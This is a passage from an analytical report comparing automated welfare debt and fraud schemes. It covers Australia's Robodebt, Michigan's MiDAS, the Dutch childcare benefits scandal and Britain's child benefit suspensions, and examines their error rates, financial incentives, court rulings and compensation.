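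In AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), Carney had already written that the tribunal generally did not fail people who had the stamina to get through the department's internal reviews and a hearing. Its failure was that a ruling for one person did not help the next person. Its replacement must publish decisions that contain significant legal conclusions. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court said that the government could have avoided the distress by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

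Carney had served on the tribunal for almost 40 years when his term ended in September 2017 and the government did not renew it. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Leaving the tribunal freed him to speak, and his 2018 article on the scheme helped persuade Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm but never asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

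### What the Ombudsman concluded

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could examine the scheme without waiting for individuals to appeal. His office began investigating the scheme, including its legality, in January 2017.

Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January but did not mention the 2014 legal advice. Two days later, one of them asked the department's lawyers for new advice, which defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this new advice was wrong, and that its author was under pressure and most likely knew it was wrong. In February the Ombudsman asked for any legal advice on averaging, but Social Services held back the 2014 advice.

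The Ombudsman's staff then noticed that the brief Morrison had signed, which they had received from Human Services, referred to legislative change, and they asked again. This time Social Services supplied both pieces of advice. It said Human Services had changed the scheme in response to the earlier concerns. The Royal Commission called this explanation "plainly false".

Accounts differ on what the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that he found the scheme complied with legislative and policy requirements, but the Royal Commission criticised him for failing to examine whether it was lawful. The Royal Commission's more detailed account suggests that he accepted, without testing it, an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme met legislative requirements. The assurance was in a letter that he relied on heavily and printed as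 an appendix to his report. Both departments then cited the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful.

Something similar happened in February 2019, when the Ombudsman sent Human Services a draft follow-up report with a section on legality. The department's secretary replied that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that publishing the section might influence a court case, so the Ombudsman removed the section. On 27 March government lawyers told her that the claimant in that case had good prospects of winning. Two days later the Ombudsman gave her the final version, still without the section, and she did not correct what she had told him.

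The Ombudsman had the power to demand documents and answers, so he did not have to accept what the departments told him. The Royal Commission thought he should have used that power once their replies were plainly incomplete. His office preferred to cooperate with the agencies it investigated, and officials at Human Services came to see his report as negotiable.

### The court cases and the settlements

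Madeleine Masterton's case worried the department. She asked the Federal Court in February 2019 to review her debt, and Human Services recalculated it within days. Deanna Amato sued in June, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. Correcting a debt helps the person who sued, but it can end the case before a judge decides whether the method is lawful.

Two people with lawyers nevertheless led the government to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser. Human Services took five months to prepare and send the request. On 24 September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not support the debts. The minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of this advice until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and that month it conceded Amato's case.

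A class action began on the day of Robert's announcement. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging and began repaying the money it had collected. That November, on the day the trial was due to start, it settled the class action for $112 million.

The Royal Commission later referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate. An official who oversees the anti-corruption commission found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. A deputy then took over the case and heard 39 witnesses in private over 35 days. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. It also found that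 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The anti-corruption body cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services when the scheme began. The Royal Commission had been much harsher about Campbell, finding that she knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent, and that she stopped the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers from delivering a damaging report that the department had paid for. When the anti-corruption body asked the firm for records of any instruction not to deliver the report, it received eight documents, none of which contained such an instruction. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation, because key admissions they made during it cannot be used in a criminal trial.

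Evidence that the Royal Commission uncovered also reopened the class action. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each.

### How many people, and how much money?

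Published figures for Robodebt seem to contradict each other because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Discrepancies that the 2015 proposal planned to pursue |
| 1,149,190 | Reviews in the online phase and the two phases after it |
| More than 500,000 people | The government's 2023 count of "victims" |
| About 433,000 people | Those with debts raised against them |
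| About 381,000 people | Those who received refunds |
| About 125,000 people | Those registered for the 2026 settlement |

The best figure for how many people the scheme wrongly billed is 433,000. It comes from *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report that called for a Royal Commission, and a minister repeated it in 2023. The higher count in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* may include people the department reviewed without raising a debt.

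*Accountability and justice* puts the debts at $1.73 billion, and the Royal Commission puts them at $1.751 billion. The government collected and later refunded about $746 million of this, although some accounts give $751 million or $752 million. It never collected the other $1 billion or so. Adding the refunds to the total debt would count the same money twice.

These debts had no legal basis, so all of them were false positives in the sense used here, even though some people had probably been overpaid. The department could not tell who had been overpaid, or how much they owed, without their fortnightly earnings. Nobody has established how many of the 433,000 people owed nothing.

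### The savings that never came

The scheme's forecast savings grew as the government expanded it. The original proposal was forecast to save about $1 billion. The wider 2015 package was supposed to save $1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. After later budgets added more years of tax data and other extensions, the forecast total reached $4.772 billion.

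The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme actually saved $406 million, less than a tenth of that, and cost $971 million to run, defend and wind up. This left a net loss of $565 million by 2022. Adding the 2026 settlement brings the loss to about $1.1 billion.

SBS News gives a much higher cost of more than $2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly this figure, which suggests that it includes money the government demanded but never received. The figure is a reasonable measure of what the government gave up, but it overstates what the government spent.

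So the operator did not profit from Robodebt in the end. The costing was poor, partly because of the incentive to produce savings. It overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and it assumed that people would resolve most of the reviews online. Officials had the results of the 2014 test and the 2015 pilot, but the pressure to produce savings made them less willing to pass such results on, which made an honest costing less likely.

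Timing also mattered, because ministers and senior officials got credit for the savings at once. The government could count the savings in its 2015 budget before the department had collected any of the money, and by late 2016 the expanded scheme was contributing significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. The refunds came in 2020, and the largest compensation payment came in 2026 under a different government.

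At the 5 per cent discount rate used in the previous section, the $548.5 million settlement of 2026 was worth about $321 million in 2015. Even an official certain of the settlement would have weighed that against a promised saving of about $1 billion.

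## What happened when Michigan automated fraud findings and kept the penalties?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to accuse people of fraud, in most cases before any staff member had looked at the evidence. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. It later reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed. The penalties went into an account that funded the agency's own running costs, whereas the money from Robodebt went to the Australian government as a whole.

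### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS cost US$47 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, when it adopted the system. The software applied fixed rules, known as logic trees, that the agency wrote and the company Fast Enterprises coded.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS processed cases. The system looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and what employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. The program had no way to distinguish a lie from a mistake. If the claimant didn't reply, it recorded that the person had knowingly misled the agency.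 Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even when the person said the mistake was unintentional.

MiDAS then issued two notices with the same title and form number, one about the overpayment and one about the fraud, along with a bill. The person had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that someone with a good reason could appeal late. After 30 days the system sent a demand for payment and arranged to intercept state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

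Many people never replied because they had stopped claiming benefits, in some cases years earlier, and had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. In October 2014 the agency mailed a questionnaire to Michelle Davison at an address in Flint that she thinks she had already left. A notice sent there came back undelivered in November. She gave the agency her new address in December, and in January it sent a fraud finding there without resending the questionnaire. Davison says she learned of the accusation when the agency took her federal tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

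Phoning the agency was little help, because it answered only about 10 per cent of the more than 260,000 calls it received during business hours in one month of 2014, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged income, but over 13-week quarters. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in the first days of February. The agency divided this by 13 and concluded he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was out of work. Khadija Cole's file showed wages of exactly $733.45 a week for 13 weeks. On that basis, the agency claimed to have overpaid her by $4,706 and added a penalty of $18,824. Robodebt's 10 per cent fee on the same debt would have been about $471.

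### Where the penalties went

The Michigan League for Public Policy explains that repaid benefits returned to the trust fund they came from, while penalties and interest went into the penalty and interest account of a separate contingent fund. That account pays for administering unemployment insurance and sometimes for job training. The penalty was twice the overpayment for sums under $500 and four times the overpayment for larger sums. Someone overpaid by $1,000 because of an honest mistake owed $1,000. If the agency called the mistake fraud, they owed $5,000, including a $4,000 penalty that would go into the agency's account.

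The account held $3.1 million in 2011 and $154.7 million in 2016. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The following year's budget used $68 million from the account, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Legislators who had no part in running MiDAS therefore also gained from the penalties.

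MiDAS does not explain all of this growth. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within a year of the system's launch, and Gilman gives the same two numbers as annual collections. But $3.1 million was the balance two years before the launch. According to a fiscal brief from the Michigan House of Representatives, the account's annual revenue rose every year from $13.1 million in fiscal year 2009–10 to a peak of $61.0 million in 2015–16. Revenue had been growing for three years before MiDAS started, and it included charges on employers who paid their contributions late.

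The refunds suggest that the agency collected less from false findings than it billed. It set aside $20.8 million, or about $470 per reversed case, for people whose findings it reversed, and part of this money came from the trust fund. The $20.8 million equals about a seventh of the penalty account's growth between 2011 and 2016. In a batch of reversals from early 2017, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of cases. In the others, it had often collected none of the penalty. G in the earlier formula averaged a few hundred dollars, but the system produced each finding with almost no labour.

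### How many findings were wrong?

The error rates reported for MiDAS cover different groups of cases. Associated Press (2017) reported the results of the first review. The agency published the later results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

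| Cases reviewed | Number | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated findings, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Findings with some staff involvement, early 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Automated findings, final review (August 2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Findings with some staff involvement, final review | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All findings in the final review | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

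The widely quoted 93 per cent error rate covers only the first batch of automated findings. If the 40,195 automated cases in the final review include that batch, about three-quarters of the remaining ones were wrong. Kohl applies the 93 per cent rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 were false, some 12,000 more than the agency reversed.

Cases that staff had handled were wrong 44 per cent of the time, which was about half the rate for automated cases but still terrible. Staff used the same logic trees as the computer, so a person could reach the same false finding by following the rules. It was also unclear which cases staff had actually handled. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another of the people accused, but the log recorded automatic changes, seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

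Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency said that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Its progress report a few months earlier gives a somewhat different picture of the cases with staff involvement, where 72 per cent of the reversals came from averaged wages, a method the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of these people may have been working while they claimed, but the agency could not prove it. All the reversed findings were still false positives, because the penalty was for fraud and the agency had no adequate evidence of it.

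The final review is unusually valuable because it covered only people who had not appealed. Another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period had gone through appeals, an appeal rate of about 7 per cent. Even if every one of those findings was wrong, only about one false finding in ten reached an appeal. Someone who estimated the error rate by counting successful appeals as a share of all findings would have put it at 7 per cent at most, when it was at least 65 per cent.

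The results of the appeals suggested the opposite. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported the state auditor's finding that judges upheld the agency in just 8 per cent of fraud appeals. The other 92 per cent were not all overturned, since they include the 22 per cent of cases that judges sent back to the agency for another look. The 92 per cent figure turned out to be close to the error rate for automated findings and well above the rate for all findings. Nobody could have known how far off it was until the agency reopened the unappealed cases.

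### Did the revenue cause the errors?

Michigan's unemployment agency had financial reasons to look for more fraud. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. Around the same time, the state's auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

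CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency and managed the MiDAS project, wanted to change an agency culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". It recommended averaging earnings when the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also recommended cutting the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. But the firm wanted safeguards, including clearer questionnaires and an examiner to review the computer's recommendations. The agency adopted averaging but left out these safeguards. Its new form also dropped the old warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

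This is decent evidence that the agency wanted more fraud findings, but it does not show that the penalties were the reason. An agency whose auditor had just criticised it for missing fraud might have made the same choices. Automatic findings also let the agency manage with fewer staff, which would have been attractive even without a penalty account.

Many errors arose because MiDAS lacked data. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* indicate that some data never transferred from the old mainframe to MiDAS, and that the system could not read faxed forms that staff had scanned into another program. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly reported that he had quit his job. MiDAS still accused him of fraud, and the agency's representative conceded at his hearing that there had been no fraud.

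The agency also did badly where no penalty was at stake. Judges upheld it in only 21 per cent of appeals that did not involve fraud, although refusing benefits still saved the trust fund money. Some later errors lost the state money. An audit of fraud findings from the pandemic identified wrong penalties in 84 per cent of a random sample, and overall the agency had charged 49 per cent too little, according to 910 News' *Unemployment agency director testifies in House committee after audit* (2024). Software errors caused much of this. An agency that had designed its software to maximise penalties would have been unlikely to undercharge, though by then it was under much closer scrutiny.

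The argument that revenue slowed the correction is stronger. Judges were blaming MiDAS for false findings by April 2014, but the agency kept making automatic findings for another 16 months. Gilman cites a report that agency managers complained about critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who then pressured those judges. In a 2021 ruling in *Cahoo*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts that Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, said he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded".

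In September 2015, a month after the agency switched off automatic fraud findings, a federal official warned that such a finding "may not be made by an automated system". The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, replied that the regulations contained no such limit. The first large review of past findings came only in 2016, after Congressman Sander Levin asked for it. The agency kept collecting in the meantime, and between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from Mendyk's tax refunds and wages.

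Fear of lawsuits or embarrassment could also explain much of this delay. Bad data, averaging and the rule that treated silence as guilt most likely caused the errors, and the agency probably tolerated them for longer because they cost it so little. Kohl points out that the agency charged claimants interest but paid none when its own payments were late. The evidence that money shaped the design is stronger for Robodebt, where the promised savings depended on averaging.

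### Lawsuits and reforms

The first major lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in federal court in 2015. The state settled in early 2017, agreeing to make no more automatic fraud findings, suspend collection under the automated system and review the old cases. That year it also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* reported. In March 2025 the parties were still in court over claims that the agency had broken the agreement by freezing benefits and demanding repayments.

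Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sought damages from officials and contractors. In 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let the case continue because the complaint alleged that the state had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. In 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the court ruled for the two remaining officials. The evidence now showed that the state had not cut off ongoing benefits for any of the four remaining plaintiffs, and that the agency had sent them notices months or years before it took anything. The court did not decide whether those notices were constitutional. It held that the officials were protected because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices were inadequate. Two contractors settled in 2024 for $120,000 and $60,000.

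Grant Bauserman's case in the state courts achieved more. He had protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 before reconsidering his case. In September it found that he had been eligible and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that he could also seek damages for the violation of his state constitutional right to due process. Such claims are possible unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages under it.

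The ruling meant that a false finding could cost the state more than a refund. In January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Divided among all 43,928 reversed findings, it would be about $455 each. In April 2025, another settlement of $55 million was awaiting approval for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were resolved.

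Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and it gave people accused of fraud a right to free legal representation. The legislature cut the penalty from 400 to 100 per cent, which Kohl says is still among the highest in the country. A fraud finding on a $1,000 overpayment is now worth $1,000 to the penalty account instead of $4,000. The contingent fund still exists and appears in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audited Financial Statements* (2025).

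In November 2023 the US Department of Labor issued guidance that prevents states from making fraud determinations without human review. The 44 per cent error rate in cases that Michigan's staff had handled suggests that human review will not be enough if the reviewers must follow bad rules. The state has hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS for an estimated $78 million, and planned to have the new system running by 2025.

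### People who could not reopen their cases

The final review left 18,856 fraud findings in place. In March 2020 the director of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people whom MiDAS had accused. Many of them may have been people whose findings the review left in place. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated a finding as final if the person had not appealed within 30 days, even if the letter had never arrived. It was still taking money from the wages of some people who could not get a hearing on whether they had committed fraud.

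Lawyers have found ways to reopen some of these cases, but few people who have lost their jobs can afford a lawyer. Carmelita Colvin's employer had told the agency that she quit. When she applied for a job with a sheriff's office in 2017, the office turned her down because of the fraud finding and the debt. A lawyer got her a hearing in late 2019, where the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts. A judge dismissed the case in early 2020, nearly six years after the accusation.

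Others gave up their defence in bankruptcy. Mendyk maintained that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake, but in April 2017 she signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. Cole had signed an admission two weeks earlier. Karl Williams, who joined Bauserman's lawsuit, lost his claim because he had missed a six-month deadline. In 2019 a state representative introduced a bill to use the contingent fund to compensate victims of false computer-generated fraud findings, and the House sent it to its commerce committee (MichiganVotes, *2019 House Bill 4900*, 2019).

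## What happened in European benefits systems under pressure to recover money?

The Dutch tax authority reclaimed a whole year of childcare benefit from parents who had made small mistakes. From 2013, the savings on benefit payments had to cover the cost of its extra checks. The country's highest administrative court upheld the demands for repayment until October 2019, so appealing rarely helped. In Britain, the tax authority stopped child benefit for about 14,000 eligible families in 2025 under a scheme it expected to save £366 million, but restored most of the payments within months. Critics of scoring systems in France, Denmark and Sweden have mostly objected to bias.

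### A year's benefit for a small mistake

Since 2005 the Netherlands has helped parents pay for childcare. The tax authority's benefits department pays part of the cost in advance, parents pay the rest, and the poorest families receive the most. Until 2011 its computers could check claims only afterwards, sometimes five years later. If officials found a missing signature, or a parent who had not paid their full share, they reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach.

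In an invented example, a family's childcare cost €12,000 in a year. The benefit covered 90 per cent, or €10,800, but the parents paid only €700 of the remaining €1,200. They had therefore spent €11,500 on childcare, which would justify a benefit of €10,350 at the same rate, so a proportionate correction would have been €450. Under the department's rule, they owed the full €10,800, although the money had already gone to the childminder. The department stood to gain 24 times the real overpayment from this mistake. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, the parents had to repay in 24 monthly instalments of €450.

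Officials readily assumed malice or gross negligence. They rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal repayment plan on this ground, often because a parent had reported late that the childcare had ended.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes how the tax office ruled that a mother named Gerda had committed fraud, stopped all her benefits and demanded €1,500 a month, more than she earned. When she and her husband fell behind, the fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, which would have taken almost nine and a half years to pay off at €1,500 a month. The couple's two daughters went into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (September 2026) reported that the daughters of Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, apparently the same family, had recently come home.

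Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, although this figure does not show how many of the removals the debts caused.

### The risk model and the fraud teams

In spring 2013 the Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers promised tougher action, and the benefits department began checking more applications before paying them. A risk-classification model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators to select applications for staff to examine by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the process had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018 because the model used applicants' nationality.

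The model only selected applications for checking, although it is the reason people often call this an algorithm scandal. Staff created the debts by applying the all-or-nothing rule, and many of the worst cases began with a tip from a colleague or a municipal health inspector.

These tips went to a team called CAF, which the tax authority set up in August 2013 to pursue "facilitators", meaning people or businesses that organised fraud. When CAF suspected a childcare agency, the benefits department could stop payments to all of the agency's customers. The team's director said that 80 per cent of these customers were "bad" and 20 per cent "good", but he told the inquiry he had no particular evidence for these percentages. Even by this guess, the tax authority was willing to pursue one innocent parent for every four guilty ones. In February 2014 it also lowered the standard for stopping a benefit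 from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

The CAF 11 case eventually exposed the practice. In April 2014 an official ordered the department to stop the benefits of about 302 parents who used one childminding agency. Investigators did not visit the agency to check its records until late May, and they then agreed with prosecutors that there was no evidence of fraud there. The department still demanded large numbers of documents from the parents, who could lose several years of benefit if a single one was missing.

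The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, tried to put bad childminding agencies out of business by reclaiming benefits from the parents who used them, leaving those parents in debt. The ministry knew beforehand that many agencies had faulty contracts and that about 80 per cent had no timesheets, so it could expect to find mistakes almost everywhere.

### Checks that had to pay for themselves

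By the end of summer 2013, the Ministry of Finance had drawn up a "business case" that gave the benefits department €25 million a year for extra checks, €16.5 million of it from the childcare budget. The department had to earn back the whole sum each year by reducing the benefits it paid incorrectly. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the department, testified that the money allowed it to take on about 100 staff and that the contributing ministries wanted it back.

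In December 2018 this requirement delayed the correction of errors. On her second day as Blankestijn's successor, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The department had moved the staff who should have handled them onto checks so that it could complete the business case.

An official advisory committee later called the business case an entirely inappropriate incentive that had led to a form of moral corruption. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister in 2013, said he had not known that the department would carry it out this way, and that it was a "perverse incentive" if it had worked as a target. Blankestijn defended it by saying the savings came from ordinary work, such as rejecting applicants who did not live in the Netherlands. That may be true of much of the money, but the inquiry did not establish how much came from all-or-nothing debts.

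The all-or-nothing rule was older than the business case, so the business case cannot have created it. In 2009 the department asked the government's lawyer whether it could cut the benefit to zero when parents had not paid their share. He called this reading "arguable", but said that a lower benefit was also possible and that each case needed its own assessment. The department chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contributions, but officials at Social Affairs opposed the change.

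The financial motive is therefore better documented here than in Michigan, but it explains only part of the harm. The strict rule made the debts large, and the business case gave the department a reason to keep looking for mistakes and to put objections last.

### Why the courts agreed for years

In a paper for the 2020 inquiry, the law professor S.E. Zijlstra traced how the Council of State's judicial division, the highest Dutch court for benefits cases, defended the strict rule. Parents could receive the benefit only if they proved that they had paid all their childcare costs. If they could not, their benefit for the year was zero, so every advance they had received was an overpayment. Section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits made parents liable for any overpayment in full, and the court concluded that officials had no power to ask for less.

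Dutch law normally forbids decisions whose harm is out of proportion to their purpose. But the court held that this principle applied only where officials had a choice, and that here they had none. It also rejected an argument based on the European right to property, reasoning that an advance payment did not yet belong to the parent.

The first step was the weak one, because the legislation did not explicitly say that parents who paid part of the cost should get nothing. It did lack a hardship clause. The Council of State's advisory department had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet wanted the benefits department to run like a machine, without exceptions.

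In December 2012 Weekers was planning, in one large case, to reclaim from parents only the contributions they had not paid. That month the court upheld full recovery, and his officials told him he no longer had any other legal option. The department had chosen the strict reading of the law itself and asked the courts to confirm it, but once they did, it treated that reading as a legal duty.

On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the rule, although the legislation had not changed. It now read a section of the Childcare Act, which bases the benefit on the costs of childcare, as allowing a smaller benefit for parents who had paid part of those costs. Officials therefore had a choice, and had to consider whether the result was proportionate. Two weeks earlier, two junior ministers had decided to work out a proportionate system.

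In 2021 the court reviewed its own record and acknowledged that it should have dropped the strict reading sooner. In a separate review, the district courts found that their judges had generally followed the higher court even when the outcomes troubled them.

In Australia, the tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging, but the department kept using it. Dutch parents had a harder problem because the courts agreed with the tax authority. Many of the debts were correct under the courts' interpretation of the law at the time, so an audit in 2018 could have reported a low error rate while families were losing their homes.

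### Two inquiries and a disputed number of victims

Sandra Palmen, now the junior minister in charge of redress, argued in a March 2017 memo for compensating the CAF 11 parents, but nobody told Eric Wiebes, the junior minister at the time. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the department's treatment of these parents in August 2017, but the department kept collecting debts in similar cases until parliament made it stop in November 2019.

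The 2020 inquiry blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. A second inquiry examined how the scandal could have happened and published its findings in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "Blind to people and the law". According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), it found that officials had come to see social security mainly as something to protect from fraud, while spending cuts and digitisation left people with less help filling in forms.

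More than 69,000 people applied to be recognised as victims, and a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, reports that the government had assessed all of them by the end of 2025. About 44,000 received compensation. Answers to questions from the Eerste Kamer (2026), parliament's upper house, give an average payment of about €40,400 and a total of just over €1.7 billion. About 60 per cent received the minimum of €30,000.

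The number of real victims may be much lower. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the government accepted their claims that the department had stopped their benefits without a letter giving them a chance to respond. Records showed that many had received such letters, but successive junior ministers blocked the use of those records. At €30,000 each, payments to these 20,000 people would total at least €600 million.

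The ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It said it had assumed the records were incomplete and could not give a number without reassessing every file. It will not ask for the money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If NRC's sources are right, at most about 24,000 of the people compensated were victims.

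The budget for the whole redress operation, which also covers additional damages and help with debts, is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. If the business case had earned back its €25 million every year from 2014 to 2019, it would have brought in €150 million, one-eightieth of the redress budget. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government aims to finish the financial part by the end of 2027 but will probably miss this date, and that each year of delay costs about €200 million.

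The cost to the state could still grow. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to written questions to the government (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). Families are also still waiting for a promised review of the decisions to take children into care, but EenVandaag says the review will not go ahead for now.

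### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0 per cent of spending on the benefit, mostly because people had not reported changes such as moving abroad. In 2024 it tested whether Home Office travel records could identify claimants who had left the country.

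The pilot worked fairly well. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs that the person still had a job in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the 3,656 people left after this check and found 61 per cent of them ineligible. It then forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

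For the full scheme, which began in August 2025, HMRC dropped the payroll check at the start. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares the results.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible, or cleared by payroll records | 1,938 (46%) | 14,156 (59%) |
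| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot of the child benefit anti-fraud scheme, the payroll check cleared 527 of the 1,938 claimants before they lost any money. In the rollout, all 14,156 had their payments suspended first. The travel records included flights that people had booked but not taken. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also missed returns by ferry or across the Irish land border by people who had flown out. Many parents then had to answer 73 questions on a 14-page form.

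The 59 per cent figure is only an approximate error rate. HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who were ineligible. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that HMRC had earlier told MPs it had resumed 17,048 payments, which would be 72 per cent. HMRC then found errors in how it had recorded the data and cut the number of eligible claimants to 13,700, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

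HMRC corrected the errors much faster than the Dutch, Australian or Michigan authorities had. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, it stopped opening cases and ran a simpler payroll check on everyone it had suspended. This restored 5,327 payments without the parents having to prove anything. By the end of December it had settled 93 per cent of the cases in which the claimant turned out to be eligible. Since March 2026 it has checked payroll records first and given people at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

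Publicity probably helped. Thousands of families lost a regular payment at about the same time, and journalists and MPs took up their complaints within weeks. A Robodebt letter about work done five years earlier was easier to ignore.

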